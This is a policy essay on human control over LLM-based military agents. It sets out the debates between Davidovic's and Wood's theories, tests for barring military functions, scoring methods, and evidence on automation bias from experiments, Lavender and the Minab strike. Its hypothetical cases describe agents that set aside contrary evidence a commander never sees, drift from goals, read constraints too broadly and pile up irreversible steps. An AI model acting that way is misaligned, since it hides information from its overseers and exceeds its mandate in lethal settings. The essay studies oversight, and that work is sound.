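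| Stopping | Accepts 78 per cent | Asked the commander how sure it needed to be | Initiative |
| Reporting | Shows truck 4, the percentage and three images | Shown the phone call as well | Goal-orientedness |

The commander asked where the hostage was, but the answer also makes the other five trucks look fairly safe to hit. One of them, truck 2, is carrying rockets towards the town. The commander knows that 78 per cent leaves a 22 per cent chance that the agent is wrong, decides that the rockets justify the risk, and orders a strike on truck 2, which is also carrying the hostage.

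The commander weighed a serious risk and made a decision, but the phone call, which was the best reason to hold fire, never appeared on the screen. If an investigator asked why the hostage died, most people would start with the call and the tarpaulin, and Davidovic's argument depends on that answer. Others would start with the commander's decision to fire despite a 22 per cent chance of error, an explanation that includes human judgment.

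### How strict the explanation test is

Davidovic's wording allows both answers. She asks in one place that human judgment be a "key part" of the explanation and the justification, and in another only that it form at least a part. The commander meets the weaker requirement, because any honest account of the strike would mention the order and the acceptance of risk. The commander may fail the stronger one, since the agent settled the facts that made truck 2 look safe. The argument depends on the stronger requirement, which probably not every state has accepted. As Türkiye's statement in Geneva showed, some states regard human judgment only as a way of complying with existing law.

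The result also depends on which question the explanation has to answer. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) describes agents, such as driverless taxis, as systems that work out how to meet the goals and constraints people give them. A passenger's choice explains why the taxi went to the station, but not why it braked on the bridge. Similarly, a human decision can explain why a brigade attacked rocket launchers tonight even if an agent did all the searching, but it may not explain why the brigade hit a particular truck. Davidovic asks the narrower question, about the particular target. She has some legal basis for this, because attackers have to verify their targets as far as is feasible and an investigator would want to know what went wrong in a particular strike.

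The premise that data fusion and analysis largely determine the target can also be challenged. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) distinguish systems that process intelligence from systems that nominate targets. They argue that handing over analysis need not replace human judgment on the gravest decisions, such as whom to kill, but that handing over nomination may. They concede in a footnote that both kinds of system can make the same mistakes, with the same severity.

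The hostage case is hard to place in their scheme. Locating a captive is intelligence work, and the agent nominated no target, but its answer removed the main reason not to hit truck 2. Davidovic's premise seems right when the main uncertainty is the target's identity. It is weaker when everyone already knows what the object is and the question is whether destroying it is worth the civilian harm. If an agent finds a bridge and a commander decides to destroy it with a market nearby, the commander's decision is the one that most needs explaining.

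### Whether judgment before deployment is enough

One objection is that people have already exercised their judgment by the time an agent starts work. Engineers designed it, testers examined it, and a commander who knew the test results chose to use it. International proposals on autonomous weapons allow some of the human judgment to be exercised before activation, so it is not obvious why an agent that only analyses data should need more.

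Suppose the agent found the right truck in 930 of 1,000 test convoys. A commander who knows this, and knows that the agent performs worse after dark, has good reason to rely on it by day. Doctors treat patients based on laboratory results without repeating the tests themselves, and we still say they exercise judgment.

Davidovic agrees that people need not make the decision at every step, but argues that at some point their judgment is too far from the outcome to serve its purposes. An agent turns intent into sub-goals and changes its plan based on context and memory, so neither the developers' intentions nor the commander's could sufficiently explain a particular result. The commander trusted the agent because of its 930 successes, but those don't explain why it discounted the phone call.

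How far this reply succeeds depends on what human judgment is for, and Davidovic's earlier work gives her critics some support. In *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI* (2023), she argued that when the purpose is safety, the human's place should depend only on evidence of "whatever works more effectively". That could mean involving people only in testing. She also wrote that the mere appearance of control can sometimes support trust in an institution, and a final signature provides at least that appearance. Her 2026 conclusion that the human presence is ineffectual "for almost any purpose" is therefore too broad.

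The reply is stronger when the purpose is responsibility. Davidovic wrote in 2023 that a person who is to be held responsible probably needs enough explanation to form a justified belief. A test score can justify relying on an agent in general, but it gives the commander much less reason to believe that the hostage is not on truck 2, particularly if nobody tested convoys in which a phone call contradicted the cameras.

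Lasting memory adds a further difficulty because tests show only how an agent behaved when it was tested. Richard and colleagues' point about agents that change in service applies here, because this agent may weigh phone calls differently after three months of operations. A force could wipe the memory before each mission, which would make the test results more relevant but remove one of the reasons for buying the agent.

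### Whether people can supervise an agent as it works

If testing beforehand is not enough, a person could supervise the agent during the operation. Davidovic calls this a serious objection, because true oversight would satisfy at least some of the people who insist on human judgment. But she thinks nobody could keep up with an agent that sifts enormous amounts of data, reorders its plan and draws on its own memory. The supervisor would need another AI tool to pick out the choices worth seeing, and that tool would also have to interpret the data.

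The supervisor would also be doing a different job. They would be trained to check that an agent is performing as expected, and would not be deciding whether a patch of blue is a jacket. Davidovic leaves open whether it would be enough for people to oversee agents that oversee other agents.

Older weapons give some support to the concern that agents may leave no effective human judgment. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, examined air defence systems, which an estimated 89 states operate. In the French Crotale system, software makes all the decisions in detecting and tracking a target, and the operator has limited time to override it. Bode found that operators of such systems can have nothing useful to do until they suddenly have to act. They also struggle to follow what the system is doing, and often have only a couple of seconds to decide. These difficulties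 contributed to failures in which air defences shot down airliners or hit friendly forces.

None of that evidence concerns language models. It shows that a supervisor's control can be poor, but also that the problem is decades old and that many states have accepted it in order to stop missiles. Someone who wants to prohibit LLM-based agents on this ground has to explain why the same reasoning does not apply to air defences. A possible answer is that air defences mostly face a narrow range of objects in a place the crew knows, while a data-fusion agent may face almost anything.

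A commander can supervise an agent without watching everything it does. Engineers could have the system display any strong evidence against its own recommendation, which would have shown the commander the phone call. They could also keep a permanent record of the information the agent used. *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, from INSS at the US National Defense University, considers a proposal for databases that preserve an explainable "chain of thought" behind each action. The paper calls this necessary but insufficient for military accountability, because knowing which data an algorithm weighted most heavily does not explain the ethical judgment about whether to act.

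That criticism is fair, but the commander may still be able to supply the ethical judgment. If the display shows the phone call and the commander strikes truck 2 anyway, a human decision about the risk to the hostage is part of the explanation for the hostage's death. However, an agent that set aside one call probably set aside hundreds of other items, and someone or something has to choose which of them to show.

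### The final decision and the prosecutor

Davidovic uses a comparison to argue that these concerns remain even when a person makes the final decision. A police officer tells a prosecutor that someone resembling a suspect was near the scene of a murder and that the suspect owns the same type of gun as the killer used, but leaves out an alibi supported by video. The prosecutor charges the suspect in good faith, and the mistake comes to light months later. To explain it, we would look at what the officer included and left out, and hardly at who filed the papers. Like the officer, an agent that selects the data for a strike controls what information the person making the decision sees.

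Davidovic's comparison shows that a signature is poor evidence of whose judgment produced a result. But the example favours the argument, because the officer leaves out the one item that would have cleared the suspect. An agent that gives little weight to an ambiguous phone call is more like an officer who omits one of forty witness statements from a summary. Prosecutors depend on such summaries, but we would still ask the prosecutor why a resemblance and a common type of gun seemed sufficient, and whether anybody had checked for an alibi.

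Legal systems also have remedies for selective evidence. Prosecutors can demand more evidence, disclosure rules make it harder to hide an alibi, and defence lawyers look for what is missing. A commander may have a legal adviser or a second intelligence team who can do something similar in twenty minutes but can do little in ten seconds. The comparison therefore supports a duty to disclose contrary evidence and allow enough time to read it at least as well as it supports a ban. Davidovic calls a ban the logical implication of her argument, though she considers a blanket ban unrealistic.

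### Human staffs also filter

Even before AI, commanders rarely worked from raw data. Human analysts traditionally processed it, as Wood and colleagues note. A major who has been awake for thirty hours might misfile a phone call and wrongly tell the commander that the hostage is on truck 4, leading the commander to strike truck 2. If reasoning from evidence that someone else selected is not real judgment, commanders have exercised very little judgment for as long as they have had staffs. That would be a strange conclusion, which is a reason to doubt the argument.

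Davidovic could answer from her own example, in which a police officer's bad judgment explains the wrongful charge. The officer is a person, so the explanation includes human judgment, and the same is true of the major. Her test requires human judgment somewhere in the explanation, not necessarily the commander's. A human staff therefore passes the test even if it filters badly, but if an agent replaces the major, the explanation may include no human judgment at all.

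This spares ordinary staff work, but it also makes the commander's own position irrelevant. The commander sees the same briefing whether the major or an agent prepared it, and knows equally little about the call. If replacing the major matters, it must be because of something the major contributed. Part of that contribution is accountability, since a superior can question the major, who may have to answer to a court. The major also understands without being told that losing a hostage is far worse than miscounting a convoy. An agent can answer questions too, but its answer is another output and may not match the process that produced the recommendation. These differences don't show that the agent filters less accurately, so replacing the major might even improve safety.

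Older software challenges Davidovic's argument more than human staffs do. Trained computer vision already discards much of what cameras record, and no programmer wrote down the visual patterns it relies on. She replies that people decided in advance what such tools should flag, so human decisions are still part of the explanation. That difference is real, but it is one of degree. In an earlier policy brief, *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, Bode treats agency as distributed between people and networked systems. On that view, a government would have to ask how much of the work has moved to the machine, and at which stage, before concluding that no human judgment remains.

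*Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) also warns about empty approval but rejects prohibition. It argues that confidence scores and layers of procedure can give commanders "moral insulation", so that they experience violence as technically authorised rather than as their own. It instead proposes insisting on the responsibilities of human command. That would establish who is responsible for the strike on truck 2 and might make the commander ask more questions beforehand, but it would not by itself reveal the phone call.

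### The rival theory: extending the will or offloading it

Nathan Wood, who co-wrote the article on "AI" discussed above, has made the most developed argument that a weapon can be under human control without a person watching it. His *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (Wood 2026), published online in *Ethics and Information Technology* in November 2025, defends even weapons that nobody can guide or override after launch. It came out before Davidovic's article and does not respond to it.

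Wood separates the "policy loop", in which people set the rules that a weapon follows, from the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. Meaningful control requires people in the policy loop. A soldier who wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in grid square D-14 might send an autonomous weapon to do it. The weapon relies on radar, sound and ground vibrations, and may mistake a bulldozer for a tank. The soldier therefore keeps it away from building sites, or launches it at night when farmers are unlikely to be out. Wood calls such a weapon "will-extending", because every tank it destroys is a result of what the soldier wanted.

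If the weapon hits a bulldozer anyway, Wood holds that it was still under control. The soldier knew the risk and took it, as soldiers do when they throw a grenade into a building from which the enemy is firing. Control over a weapon does not require control over everything that follows, since otherwise a gust of wind would be enough to remove it. But it does require the soldier to understand the weapon well enough to reasonably foresee what it will do.

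This account departs from an influential earlier theory in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018). In Wood's summary, that theory requires that a system respond to the relevant human moral reasons and that its actions trace back to a person who properly understands them. Wood objects with the example of a thermostat that keeps an office at the temperature its owner chose. It cannot detect that a colleague with a medical condition is about to visit. The owner has forgotten this moral reason to turn up the heating, but still controls the thermostat. Similarly, the law requires soldiers, not their weapons, to follow moral and legal reasons.

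Wood worries more about systems that advise people. They are the typical "will-offloading" systems, because the machine's recommendation comes first and influences everything the person thinks afterwards. People who simply defer to it stop acting as moral agents, even if they formally make every decision to strike. Wood accepts that, with good design and training, some advisory systems could improve a person's judgment.

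Both theories therefore allow that the commander's approval in the hostage case could involve no effective judgment, but they disagree about the cause. For Wood, the problem is deference, so a commander who distrusts the 78 per cent figure, asks what contradicts it and sends the drone back has kept control of the decision. For Davidovic, that commander is still reasoning from material the agent selected. Wood's diagnosis gives armed forces a reason to improve training and displays, while Davidovic's implies that an alert commander may not be enough.

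The disagreement is sharper when an agent manages weapons. Suppose the soldier gives the D-14 order to an LLM-based agent that directs six drones. Some of Wood's constraints hold whatever the model does. A drone with a range of five miles, for example, cannot attack a city fifty miles away. Constraints expressed in words are less reliable, because the agent may interpret them too broadly. If ordered to stop rocket fire, it could add fuel lorries to its list of targets, and the drones would no longer be doing exactly what the soldier wanted.

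Wood's assumptions also limit the defence. Wood says that responsible use will require narrow limits on time and place, and excludes systems that learn in the field. An agent with lasting memory raises much the same concern, because its behaviour changes with experience even if its underlying model is not retrained. On a strict reading, then, Wood's theory does not cover the agents that Davidovic describes. It could cover a restricted version with no memory from earlier missions and with boundaries set in hardware or ordinary code.

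### What would decide between them

Wood's theory depends on commanders being able to foresee what a system will do, and Davidovic's argument assumes that with these agents they cannot. Researchers could test this by giving forty commanders the same order and sensor data, asking them to predict which trucks the agent will flag and what evidence it will set aside, and then running the agent a hundred times to check their predictions. Next, they could change the commander's instructions and see whether the results change as intended. Finally, they could keep the instructions fixed and change the agent's memory or the underlying model.

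If the results follow the instructions, the commander's judgment explains them and Wood is right about that agent, but if they vary mainly with the memory or the model, Davidovic is right. Neither Wood nor Davidovic reports such trials, and both argue conceptually. The answer may well differ between an agent that sorts radar tracks and one that works out where a hostage is. It also matters whether commanders notice when something is missing from the information they receive, and experiments on human review are somewhat relevant to that question.

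Trials could not settle what people need to control. Robbins, in *The many meanings of meaningful human control*, lists training data, inputs and outputs among the possibilities. Wood would add the rules of use, and Davidovic the evidence and intentions behind a particular strike. The choice hardly matters for tanks in an evacuated valley, because the rules of use already explain why each tank was a target. But if there are six similar trucks and one carries a hostage, the rules explain very little about why a particular truck was a target, and Davidovic's demand for a human judgment about that truck is much harder to dismiss.

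## Tests for deciding whether a military function should be barred

Until somebody runs such trials, governments have to decide which functions to hand to agents. Six questions help sort these functions. How much does the agent's output determine who or what the force attacks? Can people anticipate and limit its effects? Can the agent change its own goals or limits? Does a person have the information, time and authority to disagree with it? Can anyone stop or undo the action? Does the outcome trace back to a person's decision?

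These tests were mostly designed for weapons. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* expressly excludes decision-support software. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) scores cyber weapons that choose their own targets. Applying either paper's tests to an agent that only advises goes beyond their original scope, though most of the questions still apply well.

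### The six tests

The question about influence on the target comes from Davidovic's explanation test, which is based on what people would point to first when accounting for a strike. A rough way to measure influence is to remove the agent's output and see whether the staff would have attacked something else. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* offers a scale by separating software that describes a situation from software that predicts what will happen or recommends what to do. Outputs other than target lists also matter. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) counts estimates of civilian harm among the uses of greatest concern. An agent that reports four people in a house instead of fourteen may settle whether the commander fires, even if it did not nominate the target.

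One test, from the ICRC, is whether a commander can anticipate and limit a weapon's effects. A commander who activates an autonomous weapon does not know which object will set it off. The ICRC therefore wants the commander to assess every strike that could happen, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active. That is feasible only if there are few possibilities. It is easier with tanks and radars, which are military by nature, than with objects whose status depends on their use. In the ICRC's example, soldiers have taken over some utility trucks, and a weapon designed to attack those trucks could be triggered by similar ones full of fleeing civilians. The commander also has to know how the sensors perform at night, in bad weather and against an enemy trying to fool them.

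Richard and colleagues conclude that existing test methods cannot support broad claims about how a whole agentic system will behave. As methods mature, they may support narrower claims, such as that an agent is reliable in one role under stated conditions. Makers of driverless cars already work this way, specifying the roads, speeds and weather a car can handle. The conditions of war are harder to specify, partly because the enemy will look for ones that nobody listed.

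An agent that can change its own goals or limits can undo all of that preparation, which is why the December text of the GGE on LAWS restricts changes to mission parameters. Compliance with this restriction is hard to check. If an agent coordinating several headquarters moves a task up its list, it may have responded correctly to new intelligence or misread the commander's intent, and Richard and colleagues point out that the two look identical from outside. There is no standard measure of goal drift yet. Ordinary code can check a rule such as "do not leave the valley", but not "respect the commander's intent".

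Sources differ on what a person needs in order to disagree. Bode (2026), in notes for a UN meeting in June, calls human control nominal when people lack the time, information or cognitive capacity for their task. Human Rights Watch lists training, information, time and procedures. Richard and colleagues list awareness, authority and time. Authority belongs on the list, though the other two sources omit it, because a lieutenant with enough time and information may still be unable to refuse if headquarters expects 200 approvals a day. Richard and colleagues also warn that a high approval rate is hard to interpret, because approvals rise both when a system becomes more reliable and when approving becomes a habit. They recommend recording rejections and the reasons for them.

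Stopping an agent does not undo what it has already done. The ICRC, like the GGE, asks for timely deactivation. Nayak and colleagues score the time between when people can see an action and when it becomes irreversible. In *The Controllability Trap*, Sahoo (2026) worries that agents will reach an irreversible outcome through a series of small steps, each authorised by someone. In the launcher example, an agent might send a drone closer, switch on a radar and move a battery forward. No single step commits anyone to an attack, but together they may expose the battery and force the commander to fire or lose it.

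Sahoo proposes giving each action an irreversibility score between 0 and 1 and adding up the scores. When the total reaches a budget set by the commander, the agent has to stop and ask for fresh authorisation. In Sahoo's hypothetical mission, eight drones have a budget of 5 each, but the group has only 25, which also limits the combined effect of modest steps taken at the same time. The weakness is that somebody has to score the actions in advance, and a simple sum can miss two steps that are harmless separately but dangerous together.

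Nayak and colleagues link the last test, tracing the outcome to a decision, to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory of meaningful human control. Nayak and colleagues give full marks for audit only if a body outside the unit can review a record of each action, but even a complete record might show that nobody made the decision. They also distinguish state responsibility from individual responsibility. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whether a person or a machine performed the act, but autonomy makes it harder to determine which individual is responsible. State responsibility alone would not satisfy the ICRC, which holds that people must determine whether an attack is lawful and remain accountable for that determination.

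Governments disagree about how much control humans must have over a weapon. Türkiye said in a United Nations transcript that the GGE's wording does not require constant direct control, a position that gives little weight to being able to stop a weapon at every moment. Greece, in another UN transcript, accepted the phrase "control and human judgment" because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. On that reading, one AI agent supervising another would not count as human control.

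### Three cases

The table applies the tests to three systems. The first orders spare parts for army vehicles from approved suppliers. The second is a ship's gun that automatically fires at incoming missiles once the captain activates it. The third is an LLM-based agent that searches drone video and intercepted calls from an inhabited district and ranks vehicles for attack. An officer approves each attack.

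| Test | Spare parts | Missile defence | Vehicle nomination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence on what the force attacks | Very little | Complete after activation, but only over fast incoming objects | High, because it determines which vehicles the officer considers |
| Effects that people can anticipate and limit | Yes, through a parts catalogue and a spending cap | Mostly, given a narrow target type and short range | Poor where civilians drive similar vehicles |
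| Ability to change its goals or limits | Can reorder priorities within the cap | None if the target profile is fixed | Considerable if it interprets the goal and keeps its memory |
| Information, time and authority to disagree | Days to query an order | Good before activation, seconds for each missile | Depends on staffing, and the officer may not see evidence the agent set aside |
| Stopping or undoing | Staff can cancel or return most orders | Crew can switch it off but cannot undo a hit | Officer can reject a nomination but cannot undo a strike |
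| Tracing to a decision | Budget holder | Captain who activated it | Officer who approved, though the reasons for the nomination may be unclear |
| Best response | Permit with ordinary checks | Permit within strict limits | Suspend in this form |

The spare-parts agent passes easily as long as it handles only spare parts. Richard and colleagues describe a system that proposes moving a maintenance unit between support areas and, an hour before the main force attacks, reassigning the unit screening it. A standard testing method could treat both changes as "unit reassignments" and examine only one. A parts agent that can move maintenance units may also be able to move other units, so officials should judge an agent by the tools it can call rather than by its job title.

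The ship's gun has more autonomy than either of the other systems, but it does better on these tests than the vehicle agent. Its targets are military by nature, and the ICRC notes that crews supervise such defences and can cancel or suspend an attack. Air defences have still shot down airliners by mistake, so the captain has to know what else is flying nearby. The vehicle agent fires nothing, but it has a lot of influence in the situations where its errors are hardest to anticipate. It would come much closer to passing if it were used in an evacuated valley and told to look only for tanks.

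### When the tests conflict

The missile defence is highly predictable but leaves no time to review each shot, so an official needs a way to combine the answers. Two of the sources offer opposite methods.

Nayak and colleagues score five dimensions from 0 to 1 and add them up with weights:

control score = 0.25 × understanding + 0.25 × prediction + 0.30 × override + 0.10 × time + 0.10 × audit

The pass mark rises with *p*, the probability that the most civilian-like object the weapon might attack really is civilian:

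pass mark = 0.70 × *p* + 0.28

At *p* = 0.85 the pass mark is 0.875, and for a wholly civilian target it is 0.98. The 0.28 comes from assuming that the military advantage must be at least 15 times the harm, a ratio no court has adopted. Nayak and colleagues also describe the weights as illustrative.

A passing total can hide a serious weakness. In their example, a system gets full marks for everything except override, where it scores 0.60. Its total is 0.88, above the pass mark of 0.875, although their standard for override alone is about 0.93. They therefore require a separate check of each dimension. The vehicle agent would also benefit from this flaw, because an officer can always reject its proposals. It would get the full 0.30 of the total assigned to override even if the officer couldn't tell which proposals to reject.

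Sahoo treats control as only as good as its weakest dimension, so the lowest individual score becomes the overall score. Applied to the five dimensions above, this rule fails the system with the poor override, but it would also fail the ship's gun, because the time available for each missile is close to zero. Banning the gun on that basis would leave the crew less safe without obviously protecting anyone else.

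Neither method accounts for why there is so little time. On the ship, the speed of the enemy's missile limits the time to act. Human Rights Watch argues that a force which chooses a fast AI-enabled method cannot use the resulting time pressure to excuse skipping precautions. The ICRC says that if a force could feasibly use a slower weapon that lets people intervene, the law may require it to do so. A shortage of time therefore counts heavily against an agent that rushes an officer into approving a strike on a parked vehicle, but much less against a defence with four seconds to act.

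Other conflicts are less dramatic. Showing an officer more contrary evidence helps until there is too much to read. Richard and colleagues also cite research in which explanations sometimes made people rely on a system even more. Stopping can also cause harm, since cancelling an interception may let the missile hit the ship.

A sensible rule would let careful judgment before activation make up for a lack of time for it afterwards, provided the target type is narrow and the enemy sets the pace. Where civilians are present, the rule should bar any use whose effects people cannot anticipate, whatever other safeguards exist.

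### Three kinds of failure

A function may lack human judgment because its nature makes judgment impossible, because present systems make it impossible, or because people could exercise judgment but don't. To tell these apart, the first question is whether the people involved could judge properly if they had all the training, staff, time and information they could reasonably use. If so, the problem is staffing or training. If they still couldn't, the next question is whether they could with a much better system, whose behaviour they could predict and whose reasoning they could inspect. If so, the problem is the limits of present systems. If not, and people couldn't exercise the judgment at an earlier stage instead, the problem is the function itself.

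The clearest example of a function that fails by its nature is letting a machine authorise the use of nuclear weapons. The Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain wants a binding instrument to keep that decision under human control, according to a UN account republished by HCSS, a research institute in The Hague. A permanent ban fits because the demand is that a person decide, which no improvement to the machine could satisfy. Missile defence is not in this category because the captain can exercise judgment before switching the system on, even though nobody can review each shot.

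If present systems are the problem, the argument supports a moratorium, a ban that lasts until certain conditions are met. Davidovic's conclusion takes this form because it covers only "current and foreseeable conditions". Human Rights Watch calls for a moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. Its conditions for lifting the moratorium include that the systems no longer use unreliable data, that they work at a speed and scale users can cope with mentally, and that they are predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable.

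Those are reasonable subjects for a test, but they have no pass marks, such as how predictable an agent has to be. A moratorium like this might never end, or might end whenever a government announced that it had met the conditions. It would work better with published trials for each function, including the kind of prediction trial that could decide between Wood's and Davidovic's positions. Richard and colleagues usefully borrow from other industries the idea of giving test evidence expiry conditions and making a named person responsible for it. Permission to use an agent could then lapse if its model, tools or memory changed substantially. The vehicle agent belongs in this group because searching for vehicles doesn't make human judgment impossible, but an officer currently has little way of knowing what the agent left out.

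Regulation makes more sense than a ban when people could exercise judgment but lack the staff or training, because a ban would give up a useful system over a staffing or training problem that can be fixed. Bode recommends letting users check an agent's output against other sources, giving them a way to challenge it, and keeping records so that concerns can be passed along the chain of command. A government could also limit how many nominations one officer handles in a shift.

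Bode argues in an earlier policy brief that problems between people and machines are not always easy to solve, and cites the long-documented difficulty people have staying vigilant. Failures that seem to come from poor training may therefore persist after good training. If well-staffed teams still miss the errors in realistic trials, officials should suspend the function rather than keep treating the failure as a staffing problem.

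### Banning a function, a technology or a configuration

A ban must also specify whether it covers a function (what the system does), a technology (what engineers build it from) or a configuration (how they set it up).

The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers comes close to banning a function. It prohibits laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, though the ICRC notes that lasers for use against equipment remain lawful. For AI, the Global Commission has proposed a red line against systems that autonomously select and engage targets. A ban on a function still applies when the technology changes, but developers can get round it by calling a target list a set of "prioritised alerts" or by adding a person who presses a button. Such a ban can also be too broad. Read literally, the red line would cover a ship's missile defence that uses AI, but not an equally autonomous one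 without AI.

A technology is easier to name in a ban, but also easier to replace. A ban on LLMs in targeting would not cover a different kind of model with the same initiative and memory. A developer could also evade it by having an LLM write thousands of targeting rules in advance and fielding only the rules. A ban on LLM-based agents throughout the armed forces would stop the parts agent as well, for no good reason. Davidovic considers a ban that avoids this overreach by specifying both a technology and a function, namely LLM-based agents for data fusion and battle management.

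Human Rights Watch's moratorium closes the LLM loophole by applying to any AI system, but it might then also cover a trained tool that only draws boxes around vehicles. That would depend largely on when an output counts as the "basis" for a decision rather than one piece of evidence among several.

A ban on a configuration would permit some versions of a system and prohibit others. The Convention on Cluster Munitions similarly exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if, among other conditions, each submunition is designed to engage a single target object and can destroy and deactivate itself. An equivalent rule might prohibit the use of agents for targeting without fixed limits on area, duration or target types. INSS also objects to a configuration. It considers agents inappropriate as "primary drivers" in military command but supports human-machine teaming. This distinction is harder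 to apply because almost any force could describe its agent as a member of the team.

This approach carries the least risk of banning something harmless, but compliance with it is the hardest to verify, because an agent's limits are settings that an operator can change in an afternoon, unlike submunitions, which inspectors can count. A network's certified description can also become outdated without anyone changing a setting. In one of Richard and colleagues' scenarios, this happens as soon as an ally's system joins a coalition network and brings its own rules of engagement.

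A permanent ban should therefore name a function, because it applies where no version of the system would be acceptable. A moratorium works better if it also specifies a configuration. It could bar the vehicle agent from nominating targets in inhabited areas unless ordinary code fixes the search area and target types, the officer sees the strongest contrary evidence, and the agent has passed trials in that configuration. The agent that orders gearboxes could stay in use unless someone gave it the power to move units.

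## How well people check machine recommendations in war

The officer who approves the vehicle agent's nominations is a safeguard only if officers usually notice when a nomination is wrong. The main reason to doubt that they do is automation bias, which can lead people to follow a wrong recommendation (an error of commission) or to do nothing because the system raised no alarm (an error of omission).

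People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct recommendations, which is known as algorithm aversion. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) point out in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. A good reviewer therefore has to accept right recommendations as well as reject wrong ones.

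### Two experiments with aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on this subject, a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, after answering, they received a recommendation that was right or wrong at random, and they could then change their answer. The survey attributed the recommendation to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and described that source as either extensively tested or still in testing.

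Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they had the chance. Some of these changes corrected a mistake, so the figure measures influence rather than error. Describing the algorithm as "extensively tested" raised switching by less than two percentage points among participants who received its advice. People who knew a little about AI changed their answers more often than people who knew almost nothing, and those with about average knowledge switched most often.

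In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey aged 25 or under who had been to university. Their main analysis uses the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves. When the algorithm was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer in an estimated 8.3 per cent of cases (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1), and the comparison group did so in an estimated 18.2 per cent (15.0 to 21.3).

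This is encouraging, but the two groups differed in much more than military training. The cadets all attended West Point, an American academy, and 72 per cent were men, while the comparison group came from nine countries and was 43 per cent male. The surveys were three years apart. In the practice rounds, the cadets got 77 per cent right and the public 52 per cent, barely better than guessing. The estimates adjust for sex, age and practice scores, but they cannot adjust for every trait that leads someone to attend West Point.

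The paper also reports algorithm aversion of about 45 per cent in both groups, but this figure seems to include many cadets who already had the right answer and had no reason to change it. It is a share of 516 cadet rounds, which is roughly the total number of easier rounds in which cadets received advice from the algorithm. The figure therefore probably does not mean that people refused nearly half of all correct advice.

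### How close this is to a targeting cell

Two differences from the experiment suggest that real reviewers would do worse than the cadets. Participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an officer reviewing a list of nominations starts from the machine's answer. The advice was also wrong about half the time, which an attentive participant could notice. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A targeting system that is right 95% of the time may therefore get less scrutiny than the algorithm in the experiment.

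Other differences favour the targeting cell. Its staff may have minutes rather than seconds, can ask a colleague or a lawyer, and know that a mistake could kill someone. The cadets were taking a 12-minute survey for a tiny amount of course credit.

The experiments also leave out much of what makes an AI agent hard to review. The advice was a bare identification without an argument, while a language model can supply fluent reasons for a wrong answer. Participants judged one picture with two possible answers and did not have to ask what was missing from the file. Neither experiment could detect errors of omission, and the cadets were students, aged about 22 on average, not serving officers. The results are good evidence that some future officers can resist wrong advice that they are able to check, but weak evidence of how well anyone would review an LLM-based agent.

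### Lavender

The best-known account of poor checking in war is the journalist Yuval Abraham's April 2024 report on Lavender, an AI system that the Israeli military used to list suspected militants in Gaza. According to the passage reproduced by Longreads (2024), early in the war the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists without requiring them to examine the underlying intelligence. One source said they spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the person was male. Officers knew that the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases and sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to a militant group.

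What the reviewer checks matters at least as much as the 20 seconds spent checking, which attracted most of the attention. Checking that a target is male will reveal a woman whom the system marked by mistake, but a man who once shared a phone with a militant would pass even if the check took 20 minutes.

As many as 37,000 Palestinians were on the list, according to Democracy Now!, which interviewed Abraham. At 20 seconds each, one officer could check every name in about 206 hours, or just over 17 twelve-hour shifts. If the 10 per cent error rate held across the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. That is not an estimate of deaths, because the army did not strike everyone on the list.

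Abraham got these figures from six unnamed Israeli intelligence sources. According to The Conversation, a parallel report in the Guardian used the same six, so the two reports do not independently confirm each other. Nover writes in *Israel's lethal AI* that the Israeli military did not deny that Lavender existed. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the Washington Post, think the claim that reviewers had only seconds was "likely incorrect". They attribute how the army used Lavender to the level of confidence that commanders were willing to accept.

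If the accounts are right, the most important human judgment was choosing that threshold, which meant deciding how many mistakes to tolerate, and the officers who looked at individual names had much less influence. Either way, the accounts describe a tool trained to recognise militants, not an agent that planned its own searches. They show how an army may treat a machine's list, but not how people cope with an agent.

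### AI-assisted targeting in Iran

There is even less information about how people checked machine recommendations in the American campaign against Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with help from Maven. Neither the article nor the officials' figures for the whole campaign include how long reviewers spent on each target or the share of nominations that were wrong.

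Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review targets is "exceedingly small". This is an informed opinion rather than a measurement. A thousand strikes in a day do not by themselves prove that review was hasty, because staff can examine fixed sites months before a war. The strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, gives more reason to think that checking went wrong.

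### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school, which stood beside a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Iranian state media put it at 168 children and 14 adults.

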